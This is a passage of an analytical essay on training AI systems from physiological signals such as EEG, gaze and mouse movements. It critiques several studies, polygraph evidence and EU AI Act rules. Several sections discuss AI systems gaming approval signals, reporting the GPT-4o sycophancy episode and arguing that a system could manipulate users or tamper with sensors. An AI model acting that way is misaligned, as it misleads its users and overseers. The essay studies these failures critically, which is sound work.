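Zhang and colleagues removed inconsistently rated trials, arguing that hesitant judgements don't produce a distinct brain response. That may be true, but a system in daily use can't leave out pictures its user is unsure about. If a fifth of pictures left people undecided and the decoder could only guess on those, its overall accuracy would fall from 80.7% to about 75%. The researchers also used at most 50 satisfied and 50 unsatisfied trials per person, a balance that would be rare in real use.

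The paper doesn't explain how the researchers divided the recordings into training and test data. The appendix mentions "folds", which suggests cross-validation, and notes that performance without calibration for each person is still limited. The 80.7% therefore probably describes a decoder trained on other recordings from the same person and session. How well the decoder would work a week later is unknown.

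The split between training and test data also matters if the volunteers all viewed the same pictures and the researchers pooled their recordings. The same picture could then have appeared in both sets, with EEG from different people. The decoder might have learned to recognise the brain's response to that picture rather than anything general about satisfaction. Keeping all recordings of a picture in the same set would prevent this.

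It is also unclear how much of the signal comes from the brain. Removing the frontal electrodes reduced accuracy the most, to 75.9%, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign of judgement in the frontal cortex. But these electrodes also pick up eye movements and facial muscle activity, and the appendix describes filtering the data but no separate step to remove these signals. Gherman and Zander, by contrast, ran their decoders both with and without signals from outside the brain. A decoder that detects frowns could still be useful, but a camera can detect them without electrodes.

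#### Whether the EEG improved the pictures

The system could rewrite each prompt up to five times. Zhang and colleagues compared the final pictures with the first ones for seven image generators and asked five people whether they were satisfied. The share of satisfactory pictures rose for every generator.

This comparison attributes everything that happens after the first picture to the EEG, but the EEG determines only whether the process continues. The rewriting model receives the original request and the latest picture, with instructions to correct whatever doesn't match. Repeated criticism and rewriting could improve the pictures without the EEG, and neither the paper nor its appendix includes a control with random or constant rewriting.

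A decoder that is right 80.7% of the time would improve the result even if rewriting did not help at all and every new picture had the same chance of being satisfactory as the first. This is because it would keep more good pictures than bad ones. The middle column below gives a rough calculation of the expected share of satisfactory pictures under this assumption, with up to five new pictures.

| Image generator | First picture | Calculated, if rewriting doesn't help | Reported with EEG |
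|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 3% | 10% | 28% |
| Wanx-v1 | 7% | 19% | 18% |
| Wan2.2 | 33% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen-image-plus | 39% | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-4o Image | 65% | 88% | 92% |
| Seedream 3.0 | 55% | 83% | 92% |
| Seedream 4.0 | 58% | 85% | 95% |

For Wanx-v1 and Wan2.2, a decoder as accurate as reported could explain the whole gain. For Stable Diffusion XL, the reported share is nearly three times the calculated one, so the rewriting probably helped. The calculation also overestimates how much the EEG could help, because a generator that draws the wrong number of coins once will probably do so again.

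Rewriting alone could explain the same results if the decoder rejected almost every picture. A decoder that accepted half of all pictures at random could not have produced the 95% satisfaction rate for Seedream 4.0. Since 42% of the first pictures were unsatisfactory, keeping half of them would have made at least 21% of the final pictures unsatisfactory, for a satisfaction rate of at most 79%. Knowing how often the decoder accepted the first picture would help to decide between the explanations, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

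The paper argues that the steady rise in quality over five rounds shows that EEG guided the process. But repeated rewriting could produce the same rise without EEG, and without a control for this, the gains can't be attributed to EEG. The appendix adds to the uncertainty because it gives success rates of around 70–75% for the strongest commercial generators, which match neither the rates for their first images nor those for their final ones.

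Zhang and colleagues evaluated their pictures with a program that estimates whether a picture matches its prompt. Letting this program decide when to stop would have been an even more useful control. The EEG would have to do better than the program, for instance by picking up a viewer's personal taste.

### What gaze and mouse movements reveal

Eye trackers and computer mice are cheaper and easier to use than EEG caps. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of 30 people as they each made 60 choices between two AI-generated pictures. A model predicted their choices with 68% accuracy from how long and how often they looked at each picture. Unlike most EEG decoders, it was not trained on any recordings of the people it was tested on.

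The last place a person looked predicted the choice even better, with 76% accuracy. People's gaze shifted towards the picture they chose about a second before they pressed the key, and when they pressed it, they were looking at that picture about 80% of the time. This is good evidence that gaze follows the decision, but it makes gaze less useful as a replacement for an explicit answer, because a person who is about to press a key will give one anyway. Over the whole trial, people looked at the chosen picture for an average of only 2.30 seconds, compared with 2.13 seconds for the other one.

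Gaze may be more useful for showing how sure a person is. People looked back and forth between the pictures more often when they were unsure of their choice (0.38 times a second, compared with 0.31 when confident). The number of switches separated confident from uncertain choices with 66% accuracy, while always guessing "uncertain" would give 55%. A developer could use this to give hesitant ratings less weight in training. Asking people how confident they are, as the researchers did, is the simplest alternative and takes one more key press.

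This approach suits reading less well than comparing two pictures, because where people look also depends on the layout and length of the text. In a laboratory study of 24 people, *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) found different reading patterns for preferred and non-preferred chatbot responses. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) studied online workers in more realistic conditions. They chatted with language models about topics of their choice while their own webcams tracked their eyes and the browser recorded their mouse movements. The final dataset covers 59 workers.

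Chang and colleagues trained models to predict which of two responses a worker preferred. They then used the predictions to train eight small language models, with a method that makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. GPT-4.1 mini scored the language models' responses from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy in predicting workers' choices | Average gain in score |
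|---|---|---|
| Workers' explicit choices | Not applicable | 0.11 |
| A model that reads the text | 55% | 0.12 |
| Webcam gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse movements | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse movements | 64% | 0.19 |

The paper's summary correctly says that implicit feedback raised accuracy from 55% to 64% and nearly tripled the gain from training, but these results come from different models. The model with 64% accuracy used gaze and mouse movements and produced a gain of 0.19. The near-tripling, to a gain of 0.35, came from a model that used mouse movements alone. Predicting preferences more accurately therefore didn't improve training here. Chang and colleagues suggest that their models overfitted the noise in the gaze data.

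The accuracies may be somewhat too high. The researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all of the data, including the parts they later tested the model on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. Some features also covered the time when workers were entering their choices, so mouse movements may partly reflect a worker moving the cursor towards an answer.

Mouse data was most informative for long responses, probably because people have to move the mouse into the text box to scroll. How far someone reads is a sensible sign of interest, though people also read on when they are confused or looking for a mistake. The models trained with mouse data produced responses about 11% shorter than before, so the training did not simply reward length.

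The experiment doesn't establish that mouse movements are better feedback than explicit choices, because the prediction models had learned from those choices. The researchers also used a different method to train on the explicit choices, which lacked the confidence estimates that the other method needs. A fairer test would ask workers how sure they were of each choice and train on those answers with the method used for the mouse data. The mouse data may have been useful mainly for identifying which choices were clear enough to learn from.

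### How far explicit ratings agree

All of these accuracies measure agreement with unreliable ratings. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% for choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better". A change to "about the same" counted as disagreement, so these figures are further above chance than they seem. With only 75 pairs, the true overall rate could plausibly be from 57% to 77%.

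The repeat rate gives a rough ceiling for decoders. Suppose each person has a stable preference and each rating matches it with the same probability *q*, ignoring ties and assuming that mistakes on the two occasions are unrelated. The two ratings then agree with probability

*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

which equals 0.68 when *q* is 0.80. A decoder that read the stable preference perfectly would therefore match a single rating only 80% of the time. Compared with this ceiling, the 64% from gaze and mouse movements and the 68% from gaze alone look better than they do against 100%. The ceiling doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues' 80.7%, because they had removed the inconsistent ratings.

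A decoder can also exceed the ceiling by predicting the mistakes people make when rating. A person's last glance before a key press shows which key they are about to press, even if they would choose differently three days later. A decoder could therefore predict ratings more accurately by tracking the act of rating, without tracking considered judgement any better.

Raters agree with each other even less than they agree with themselves. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) measured agreement in ratings of machine translations with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement between different raters was about 0.23 on a five-point scale and 0.24 when they chose between two translations. Agreement between repeated judgements by the same rater was 0.40 and 0.51,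 respectively. Choosing between two translations therefore made raters more consistent with themselves but hardly increased their agreement with each other.

Agreement between raters is much higher in some studies than in others. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people who judged pairs of language model responses to 300 prompts, above the 60–75% found elsewhere. Chang and colleagues asked two workers to score the same responses and told them to check facts online, but the correlations between the workers' overall scores were 0.25 and 0.35. The workers also rarely changed their score within a session, and 70% of comparisons favoured the current response over the previous one, which could be a bias towards the latest response.

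Other evidence suggests that some ratings don't express a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two widely used datasets and found that the same annotators often gave similar items scores at least 15 points apart. Similar items aren't identical, so some of these differences may be justified. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested annotators for choice blindness by swapping their choices for the opposite ones, and they did not notice.

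These weaknesses are a reason to look for additional information, but it doesn't have to come from the body. In *TaP*, language models agreed with human annotators up to 90% of the time, but they do worse when preferences are personal. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where some answers drew on facts about the user's life, a language model judge predicted users' strong preferences with only 59.6% accuracy. A model trained on other users' choices reached 72.8% using only the text and the stored facts. These tasks differ too much from those in the gaze and EEG studies to compare the results directly.

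The best argument for brain signals is that they may preserve information that is missing from people's explicit answers. In a study by Christopher Baker, listed in the Society for Neuroadaptive Technology programme, people did a drone task in virtual reality with deceptive advice from an AI. When the researchers combined people's answers into simulated team decisions, conventional voting was right 42.6% of the time, while a method that relied on brain signals was right 68.3% of the time, apparently because people's visual responses still reflected what they had seen after the advice had influenced their answers. The 11.7 million simulated decisions were recombinations of the same recordings, so they can't replace a test with new people and real teams. The method also depends on people having seen the correct answer, which is more likely with an object on a screen than with an error in a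 long report.

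## What happens when a system is optimised to produce signs of approval

Researchers usually test an approval decoder on outputs that nobody selected for their effect on the decoder. Once a system trains on the decoder's readings, it produces more of whatever raises them, so the earlier test results may no longer apply. Two AI researchers argued about this problem long before anyone connected EEG to a language model.

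### The argument between Hibbard and Yudkowsky

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed making very intelligent machines safe by rewarding them for human happiness and penalising them for unhappiness. Developers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise these emotions in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then fix the result as the basic values of more intelligent machines. Hibbard saw that a crude target could be dangerous. For instance, a machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people.

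Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from advanced AI, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that a euphoria drug would satisfy such a machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The design would appear to work until the machine had the power to replace people. Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would look beyond immediate signs, learn that happiness goes with family, food, freedom and friends, and promote those. He also noted that the objection applies to any definition of values based on something observable. That seems right, so the problem isn't limited to faces or brain signals.

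The dispute resumed in 2006 over whether an AI built on Hibbard's plan would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces, a scenario from a draft of a chapter that Yudkowsky (2008) later published. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called the scenario contradictory because it assumes an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI could easily tell molecular smiley-faces from human smiles, but the rule it learned from its training examples might still count both as happiness. A weak AI cannot make molecular smiley-faces, so its trainers cannot mark them as mistakes. By the time it can make them, there would be so many that the trainers' frowns would count for little.

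Hibbard pointed to a newer design from 2004, in which the AI keeps relearning what happiness looks like and is rewarded when people agree with its judgments. In a further message, Hibbard withdrew the idea of a permanently fixed recogniser and argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would classify things as most people do. Yudkowsky had already suggested that this could fail too, because the AI could make tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

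Yudkowsky makes the stronger argument about what such a system would pursue, because a system can know exactly what people want and still be rewarded for something else. Luke Muehlhauser made the same point to Hibbard in *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), saying that capability does not imply motivation. But the smiley-face example only works if the learned rule makes one particular mistake, and Hibbard had reason to doubt that a good recogniser would make it.

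In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard later accepted that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy, a failure that doesn't depend on any mistake in recognition. He still rejected the smiley-face argument but called it moot. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, he proposed that the AI instead evaluate each possible future by the values people hold now, so that it gains nothing by changing those values. But people's values also change for good reasons, and in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) Hibbard accepted that the AI must periodically update its record of them.

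A system rewarded for a physiological signal could go wrong by finding outputs that the decoder misclassifies as approval, or by changing the person so that the signal comes more easily. A chatbot that gradually gets its user used to praise would be a mild case of the second. A system with access to the equipment could also tamper with the recording, but most chatbots and robots would not have that access.

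### Picking the best of many candidates

The argument applies even to systems that are not superintelligent. In ordinary conditions, a signal tends to be higher when people approve. Optimisation selects outputs with a high signal, whether or not approval is the cause. Errors in the signal are unusually common among the highest-scoring outputs, so the link with approval may be much weaker there than it was in testing, or even reverse.

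Suppose a system generates several candidate answers, measures a person's response to each answer once, and keeps the one with the highest reading. People's considered approval of the answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each reading adds random error with a standard deviation of 2. Approval then accounts for a fifth of the variance in the readings. This reliability of 0.2 is at the low end of estimates for a few seconds of frontal asymmetry.

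In the last column of the table, the decoder also has a flaw. One answer in 1,000 has some feature that raises the decoder's reading by 15 points, but people would rate these answers 2 points below average after thinking about them. All values are rounded averages.

| Candidates | Reading of the chosen answer | Part due to approval | Part due to error | Approval if the decoder has the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
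| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 | −0.6 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 6.9 | −1.3 |

With random error alone, approval keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, but the chosen answer's reading contains more and more error, so the improvement looks larger than it is. With the flaw, approval rises at first and then falls below that of an answer picked at random. The reading still keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reading would see steady progress. Testing the decoder beforehand on 200 ordinary answers would miss the flaw about 82% of the time, because in those cases none of the answers would contain it.

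Experiments on language models have produced the same rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues in which a fixed "gold" model stood in for human judges. The researchers trained a second model to imitate the gold model's preferences, then optimised answers to score highly on the second model. The gold model's scores for those answers first rose and then fell.

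Aouad and colleagues worked out how far such optimisation can usefully go. They treat it as a choice among random candidates, much like the example above, and prove an upper limit:

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of *K* and log(1 + 2*pM*))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, *M* is the number of comparisons used to learn it, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. *K* measures how far optimisation has moved the system from its original behaviour. Choosing the best of 100 answers gives a *K* of about 3.6. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm on the right, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. The logarithm grows slowly, so a developer needs many more comparisons to make a little more optimisation worthwhile.

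They tested this with 128 requests and 8,192 answers to each, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a large gold model. The best true reward their method reached closely followed the predicted curve. The pattern held when they added noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, an error rate similar to that of many EEG decoders. This is mildly encouraging, but their noise mostly affected close choices and did not favour any kind of answer. A decoder that reacts to gloss or flattery would make errors that favour glossy or flattering answers, even when the choice is not close.

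### A tutor that raised engagement

The closest case is *NeuroChat* (Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), a language-model tutor that responds to a brain signal over a whole conversation. People wore an EEG headband, and the system calculated an engagement score every second by dividing the power of the beta rhythm by the combined power of the slower alpha and theta rhythms. The tutor received the score with each message and used it to adjust the difficulty, tone and style of its replies.

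Each of the 24 participants used both NeuroChat and an ordinary chatbot. Engagement, both measured by EEG and self-reported, was higher with NeuroChat, but short-term learning did not differ significantly. A study of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of about 0.6 standard deviations of the within-person differences, so a smaller benefit could have gone undetected.

The agreement between the EEG and the self-reports shows that the headband measured something participants recognised, but not that it was good for them. Baradari and colleagues mention a study of medical students in which those who struggled showed the highest engagement. A tutor trained to raise the engagement score could therefore learn to make lessons too hard. NeuroChat did not train on the signal, and engagement isn't approval, so the NeuroChat study shows only that a measured state can improve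 without a clear gain in the outcome people care about.

### What training on explicit approval has done

Evidence about systems trained on approval comes from ratings and choices. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

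The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, so the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

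User approval also misled OpenAI when it checked the model before release. In a trial, a small group of users seemed to like the new version, and most automated evaluations looked good, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) helps explain why ratings can reward flattery. It describes an analysis of a large set of human preferences released by Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by 11.0 points when the user also stated a belief. Those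 models were trained to sound warm, so the result isn't evidence about using approval as a reward, but it suggests that errors could also rise if a decoder of pleasant feelings favoured warm answers.

But training on preferences may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open language models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from ordinary text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. In one model, the rate of abandoning a correct answer under pressure fell from 53% to 48%.

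These results are good evidence that training on approval does not always produce flattery. They are weaker evidence about strong optimisation, because all three models learned from fixed sets of comparisons, and no user's reactions guided their answers during training. A system that adapts continually to one person's signal could behave differently.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), may reconcile the conflicting findings. It proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's high-reward answers. If flattery makes up 20% of all answers but 30% of high-reward ones, training will tend to increase it. If the shares are reversed, training should reduce it.

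These studies all concern explicit approval or models that imitate it. None recorded how a flattered user's brain or body responded, so extending them to physiological markers is an inference. The selection argument supports this inference because it applies whenever a system searches for high values of an imperfect signal. But a bodily signal could be biased differently from a rating. Developers could test for this before training by recording people's bodily responses to flattering and critical answers of equal quality and checking which kind of answer is more common among the highest readings.

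### Whether involuntary signals are harder to fake

Bodily signals might avoid the bias that politeness introduces into ratings, but a system can exploit a signal even when nobody is faking it. Involuntary signals protect people less than ratings do in this respect, because someone who enjoys flattery but sees through it can still press thumbs-down, while a decoder that reads only pleasure would miss that judgement.

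Some signals are also less involuntary than they seem. Baradari and colleagues describe Joie, a 2023 game by Angela Vujic and colleagues in which players control a running character by learning to shift their frontal alpha asymmetry, for example by imagining joyful scenes. A player who does this can raise the score without approving of anything on the screen. This second-hand description is only modest evidence of voluntary control, because it doesn't give the number of people who succeeded or the size of the shift.

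People would have a motive to produce the signal deliberately if it affected something they wanted. A paid tester could imagine a holiday to make a product look good, and a user could try to reward a chatbot for breaking its rules. Polygraph examiners have to consider similar tricks.

The possibility of learned control also makes Hibbard's later worry more concrete. If a chatbot gives more enjoyable replies whenever a user's asymmetry rises, it is doing roughly what Joie does, and the user might gradually learn to produce higher scores without trying to. The scores would rise even if the user's opinion of the answers stayed the same. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens in conversation.

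### What safeguards can do

Limiting optimisation is the simplest precaution. In the example with the flawed decoder, choosing among 100 candidates worked better than choosing among 1,000. Developers of language models commonly penalise a system for moving too far from its original behaviour, which has a similar effect. Knowing where to stop is difficult because the reading keeps rising past the best point. A limit on each update also gives little protection if the developer makes many updates in the same direction.

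Fresh human checks can locate the turning point if people judge outputs from the optimised system, not only those used to calibrate the decoder. With 1,000 candidates in the example, about 63% of the chosen answers contain the flaw, compared with 0.1% of all answers. A careful reviewer who examined five chosen answers would almost certainly see the flaw, whereas five random answers would reveal it only about once in 200 attempts.

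Such checks need considered judgement, because a quick impression may share the decoder's mistakes. They also work better if the reviewers haven't spent weeks talking to the system, which is a practical version of Hibbard's idea of judging outcomes by values the AI hasn't altered. The checks must also be able to stop a release. OpenAI's testers noticed that something was off, but the company launched the model anyway. It has since committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

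Combining several signals reduces random error. In the example without the flaw, averaging four signals with independent errors would raise the approval of the best of 100 answers from 1.1 to about 1.8. But EEG, heart rate and facial muscle signals all come from the same person, and an answer that pleases someone for a bad reason may affect all of them. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which combining several reward models reduced this kind of exploitation without eliminating it. A test of whether a program runs, or an expert's verdict on a treatment plan, would be a more independent check than another sensor. OpenAI's experience suggests that adding a signal can do harm if it takes weight away from a better one.

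Using the signal only for audits removes the direct incentive to raise it. A developer could record some users' reactions to a finished system, look for answers that caused unusual responses, and ask people what went wrong. This protection weakens if the developer trains ten versions and releases the one with the best readings, because that selects for the signal. It also weakens if the system has already been trained on something closely related, such as users' ratings. A system that has learned to please raters may also produce answers that the decoder scores highly, even if it was never trained on the decoder's output.

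## What the record of physiological tests on people shows

For about a century, examiners have used the polygraph, which records bodily reactions, to judge whether people are telling the truth. In published studies, it separates liars from truthful people about as well as the best error decoders separate an agent's good moves from its bad ones. Its history shows how a signal of that quality performs once people base decisions on it. Governments still rely on the polygraph. *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* (Loving, 2026) reports that US investigators tested about 50 military staff members while looking for the source of leaks to journalists.

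### How examiners score a polygraph test

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, relative blood pressure and often blood flow near the skin while a person answers questions. None of these signals is specific to lying, so the most common polygraph test, the comparison question test, compares reactions to two kinds of question. Relevant questions concern the matter under investigation, such as whether the person took a certain file home. Comparison questions cover things almost everyone lies about or feels unsure of, such as whether they have ever betrayed a friend's trust. Liars should react more strongly to the relevant questions, and truthful people to the comparison questions.

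Many examiners score each bodily signal on a seven-point scale, from −3 (a much stronger reaction to the relevant question) to +3 (a much stronger reaction to the comparison question), and add up the scores. They call a clearly negative total "deceptive", a clearly positive one "truthful", and anything in between inconclusive. With three relevant questions, three signals and three rounds of questioning, the total combines 27 scores, so random errors partly cancel.

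The design accounts for differences in people's baselines, because both reactions come from the same person within a few minutes. Developers could use it by mixing outputs with known errors into a session and comparing a person's reactions to those outputs with their reactions to new ones. But the test only works if truthful people worry more about the comparison questions, and an innocent person accused of theft may fear the question about the theft more.

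### The National Research Council's review

The best-known independent evaluation is the US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). Its committee estimated accuracy from 57 studies that tested people about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. It considered the research generally poor, but concluded that such tests detect lies at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" in people who haven't learned to beat them.

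The committee expected the tests to be less accurate when agencies screen employees without a particular incident in mind. An employee who is asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not know whether a careless remark at dinner counts. The examiner may not know either, so it is unclear what a correct result would be.

The committee illustrated screening with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than it thought the polygraph could achieve. A threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies would also flag 1,598 loyal employees, so only about 1 in 200 flagged people would be a spy. A stricter threshold would cut the false alarms to 39, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

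The committee advised against relying on the polygraph for employee screening. If agencies used it anyway, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors often use imperfect screening tests this way, but they usually have a more accurate follow-up test, which the polygraph lacks.

### The dispute over the polygraph's accuracy

Sixteen years later, *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (Iacono and Ben-Shakhar, 2019) reviewed the newer research and found that its quality had changed little and that the council's conclusions still stood. The paper argues that the test does better than chance but that its error rate remains unknown, and that supporters who claim an accuracy of 90% or more have misread the council's report.

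Supporters of the polygraph reply mainly by citing a larger body of data. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) combined 138 datasets and found an AUC of 0.91. On average, the test correctly identified 88% of liars and 84% of truthful people, although the researchers distrust these averages because the studies used different scoring rules. One of the three researchers worked for Converus, which sells lie-detection technology.

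The dispute over accuracy hardly matters for screening. Even with the supporters' average accuracy rates, a test of the same 10,000 employees would catch about 9 spies and flag about 1,570 loyal people. In a group of 50 with exactly one leaker, about eight innocent people would fail. Honts and colleagues excluded broad pre-employment screening from their analysis and acknowledge that the share of guilty people is probably very low in national security screening.

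The two sides also disagree about why the polygraph looks more accurate in real cases than in experiments. Test results correlated with guilt at 0.76 in field studies and 0.64 in experiments. Honts and colleagues report that accuracy rises with motivation, and people in real cases have more to lose. But when they analysed the experiments separately, they found that incentives made no significant difference. The evidence for an effect of motivation therefore comes largely from the field studies, where it is hardest to establish who lied.

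Field researchers often use confessions to establish guilt, and a thought experiment by William Iacono shows how this can mislead them. Suppose police investigate 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, using a polygraph that is no better than a coin toss. They test the guilty suspect first in half the cases and stop if the first suspect fails. Of the guilty suspects who fail, 20% confess under questioning, and nobody else confesses.

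In this example, 300 guilty suspects fail and 60 of them confess. In 20 of those 60 cases, police had already tested the innocent suspect, who had passed. A researcher who studied only cases with confessions would find 80 test results, all correct, and conclude that the coin toss was perfect. The test's mistakes would be missing because they did not lead to confessions.

Honts and Thurber reply to this argument in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). They object that police have other evidence, that people also confess for other reasons, and that no study they know of has found the test to perform at chance. They also cite field studies that did not depend on confessions. These are good reasons to doubt that selection explains all of the polygraph's apparent accuracy, but a weaker selection effect could still inflate the field results.

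A developer could easily make the same mistake with an approval decoder. If reviewers examine only the AI outputs that the decoder flags, they will confirm some real errors but never find the ones it missed. To find those, they also need to check a random sample of unflagged outputs.

### Emotion recognition and consumer EEG

Companies sell software that infers emotions from faces, voices and other signals for uses such as recruitment, marketing and call centres. EU legislators questioned the software's scientific basis in the preamble to the AI Act, citing "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". They relied partly on the same review by Barrett and colleagues that found facial movements insufficient for diagnosing emotions, so their judgement isn't separate evidence about how well current products work.

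US defence officials have kept some of these methods out of their polygraph research, at least for now. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the Pentagon had been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When asked about critics' concerns, the agency that vets security clearances said its current polygraph research does not include facial coding, micro-expressions or voice analysis, though it will keep monitoring these technologies. It did not address AI models that look for deceptive patterns in language. These officials have a strong interest in judging trustworthiness and apparently don't consider the excluded methods ready, although their decision does not measure the methods' accuracy.

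Consumer researchers use EEG to find out what people like and might buy. *Is EEG Suitable for Marketing Research?*, a systematic review, warns against "blind optimism" and recommends planning studies like clinical trials, with control conditions and checks on whether the results hold up.

Another difficulty is that these studies try to predict what people say they prefer, which a company can find out by asking. *A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures* (Byrne, Bonfiglio and colleagues, 2022), for example, looked for the EEG measures that most consistently reflect self-reported preference. EEG is therefore worth using only if adding it to ratings predicts later purchases better than ratings alone. Even that result would support using EEG to oversee AI less strongly than using it in marketing, because people also buy things they regret.

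### When the person wearing the sensors is the judge

Several of the polygraph's problems are milder in AI feedback, because the person wearing the sensors is the judge rather than the suspect. A failed polygraph can end a career, while a false alarm about a chatbot's answer may only mean that someone has to look at it again. Raters also usually have less to fear or hide. Most importantly, the system can follow up an unusual reaction by asking the rater what was wrong. A polygraph examiner can ask a suspect too, but has already decided not to rely on the suspect's answer.

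Asking good questions may help more than adding sensors. People who try to spot lies without any method are right only about 54% of the time. The polygraph does better, but *Lie Detection*, a review of the available methods, reports that systematic analysis of what people say does too. Similarly, a developer might learn more from asking raters to explain their choices than from recording their brain activity.

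The National Research Council thought polygraph screening could deter wrongdoing and prompt admissions even if the test was inaccurate, because employees believed it worked. An AI system that learns from a decoder gets no such benefit, because it learns only from the information in the readings, however much the rater trusts the equipment.

The council cites evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to a polygraph test the way examiners expect liars to react. An approval decoder would use people's reactions to judge an AI, so the people it reads poorly would lose influence over the AI. Suppose its labels are right 80% of the time for one group and 60% for another. Random errors would shrink the first group's measured preferences to 60% of their true size and the second group's to 20%, so each label from the first group would count three times as much as one from the second.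 Developers should therefore report accuracy for each group as well as the average.

The council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to neglect other security measures. An AI developer who trusts a decoder too much might likewise cut back on expert reviews.

The council also noted that people can deliberately alter every signal the polygraph measures. Raters would have more reason to try if their employer used the recordings to find out who is bored or dislikes the company's product.

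### Whether paid raters may wear sensors in Europe

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work and in education, except "for medical or safety reasons". The Act defines emotion recognition systems as those for "identifying and inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from biometric data. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission reads these terms, but they do not bind the courts.

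A company that paid raters to wear EEG caps and decoded their satisfaction would probably fall under the ban. Under the guidelines, EEG, heartbeats and eye tracking are biometric data, and satisfaction is on the Act's list of emotions. The ban covers virtual workplaces, and it applies to contractors and volunteers as well as employees. It would apply even if the company built the decoder itself, because using the decoder counts as putting it into service.

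An approval decoder is meant to read raters' reactions, even if the company only wants to evaluate the AI. This weakens any claim to the exemption that the guidelines give some systems that pick up workers' emotions incidentally, such as cameras that look for aggression in a football crowd and also film the security staff. The company has a better argument in the rule for call centres, which may use emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results cannot affect the working relationship. It might claim similar treatment if it kept the readings out of decisions about pay and future work, but the guidelines don't address this case.

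The safety exception would probably not cover a general wish to make AI safer, because the Commission limits it to uses that are strictly necessary to protect life and health. The table shows how the rules would probably apply in several situations.

| Situation | Likely position under the emotion-recognition ban |
|---|---|
| Volunteers help researchers develop a new decoder in a laboratory | Excluded as research, though data protection law still applies |
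| Paid raters wear sensors that feed a finished satisfaction decoder | Probably prohibited |
| Paid raters wear caps that detect only error responses | Unclear, because an error response isn't obviously an emotion but surprise is on the list |
| A school requires students to use a tutor that reads their interest | Prohibited |
| Someone learns a language at home with the same kind of tutor | Not prohibited |
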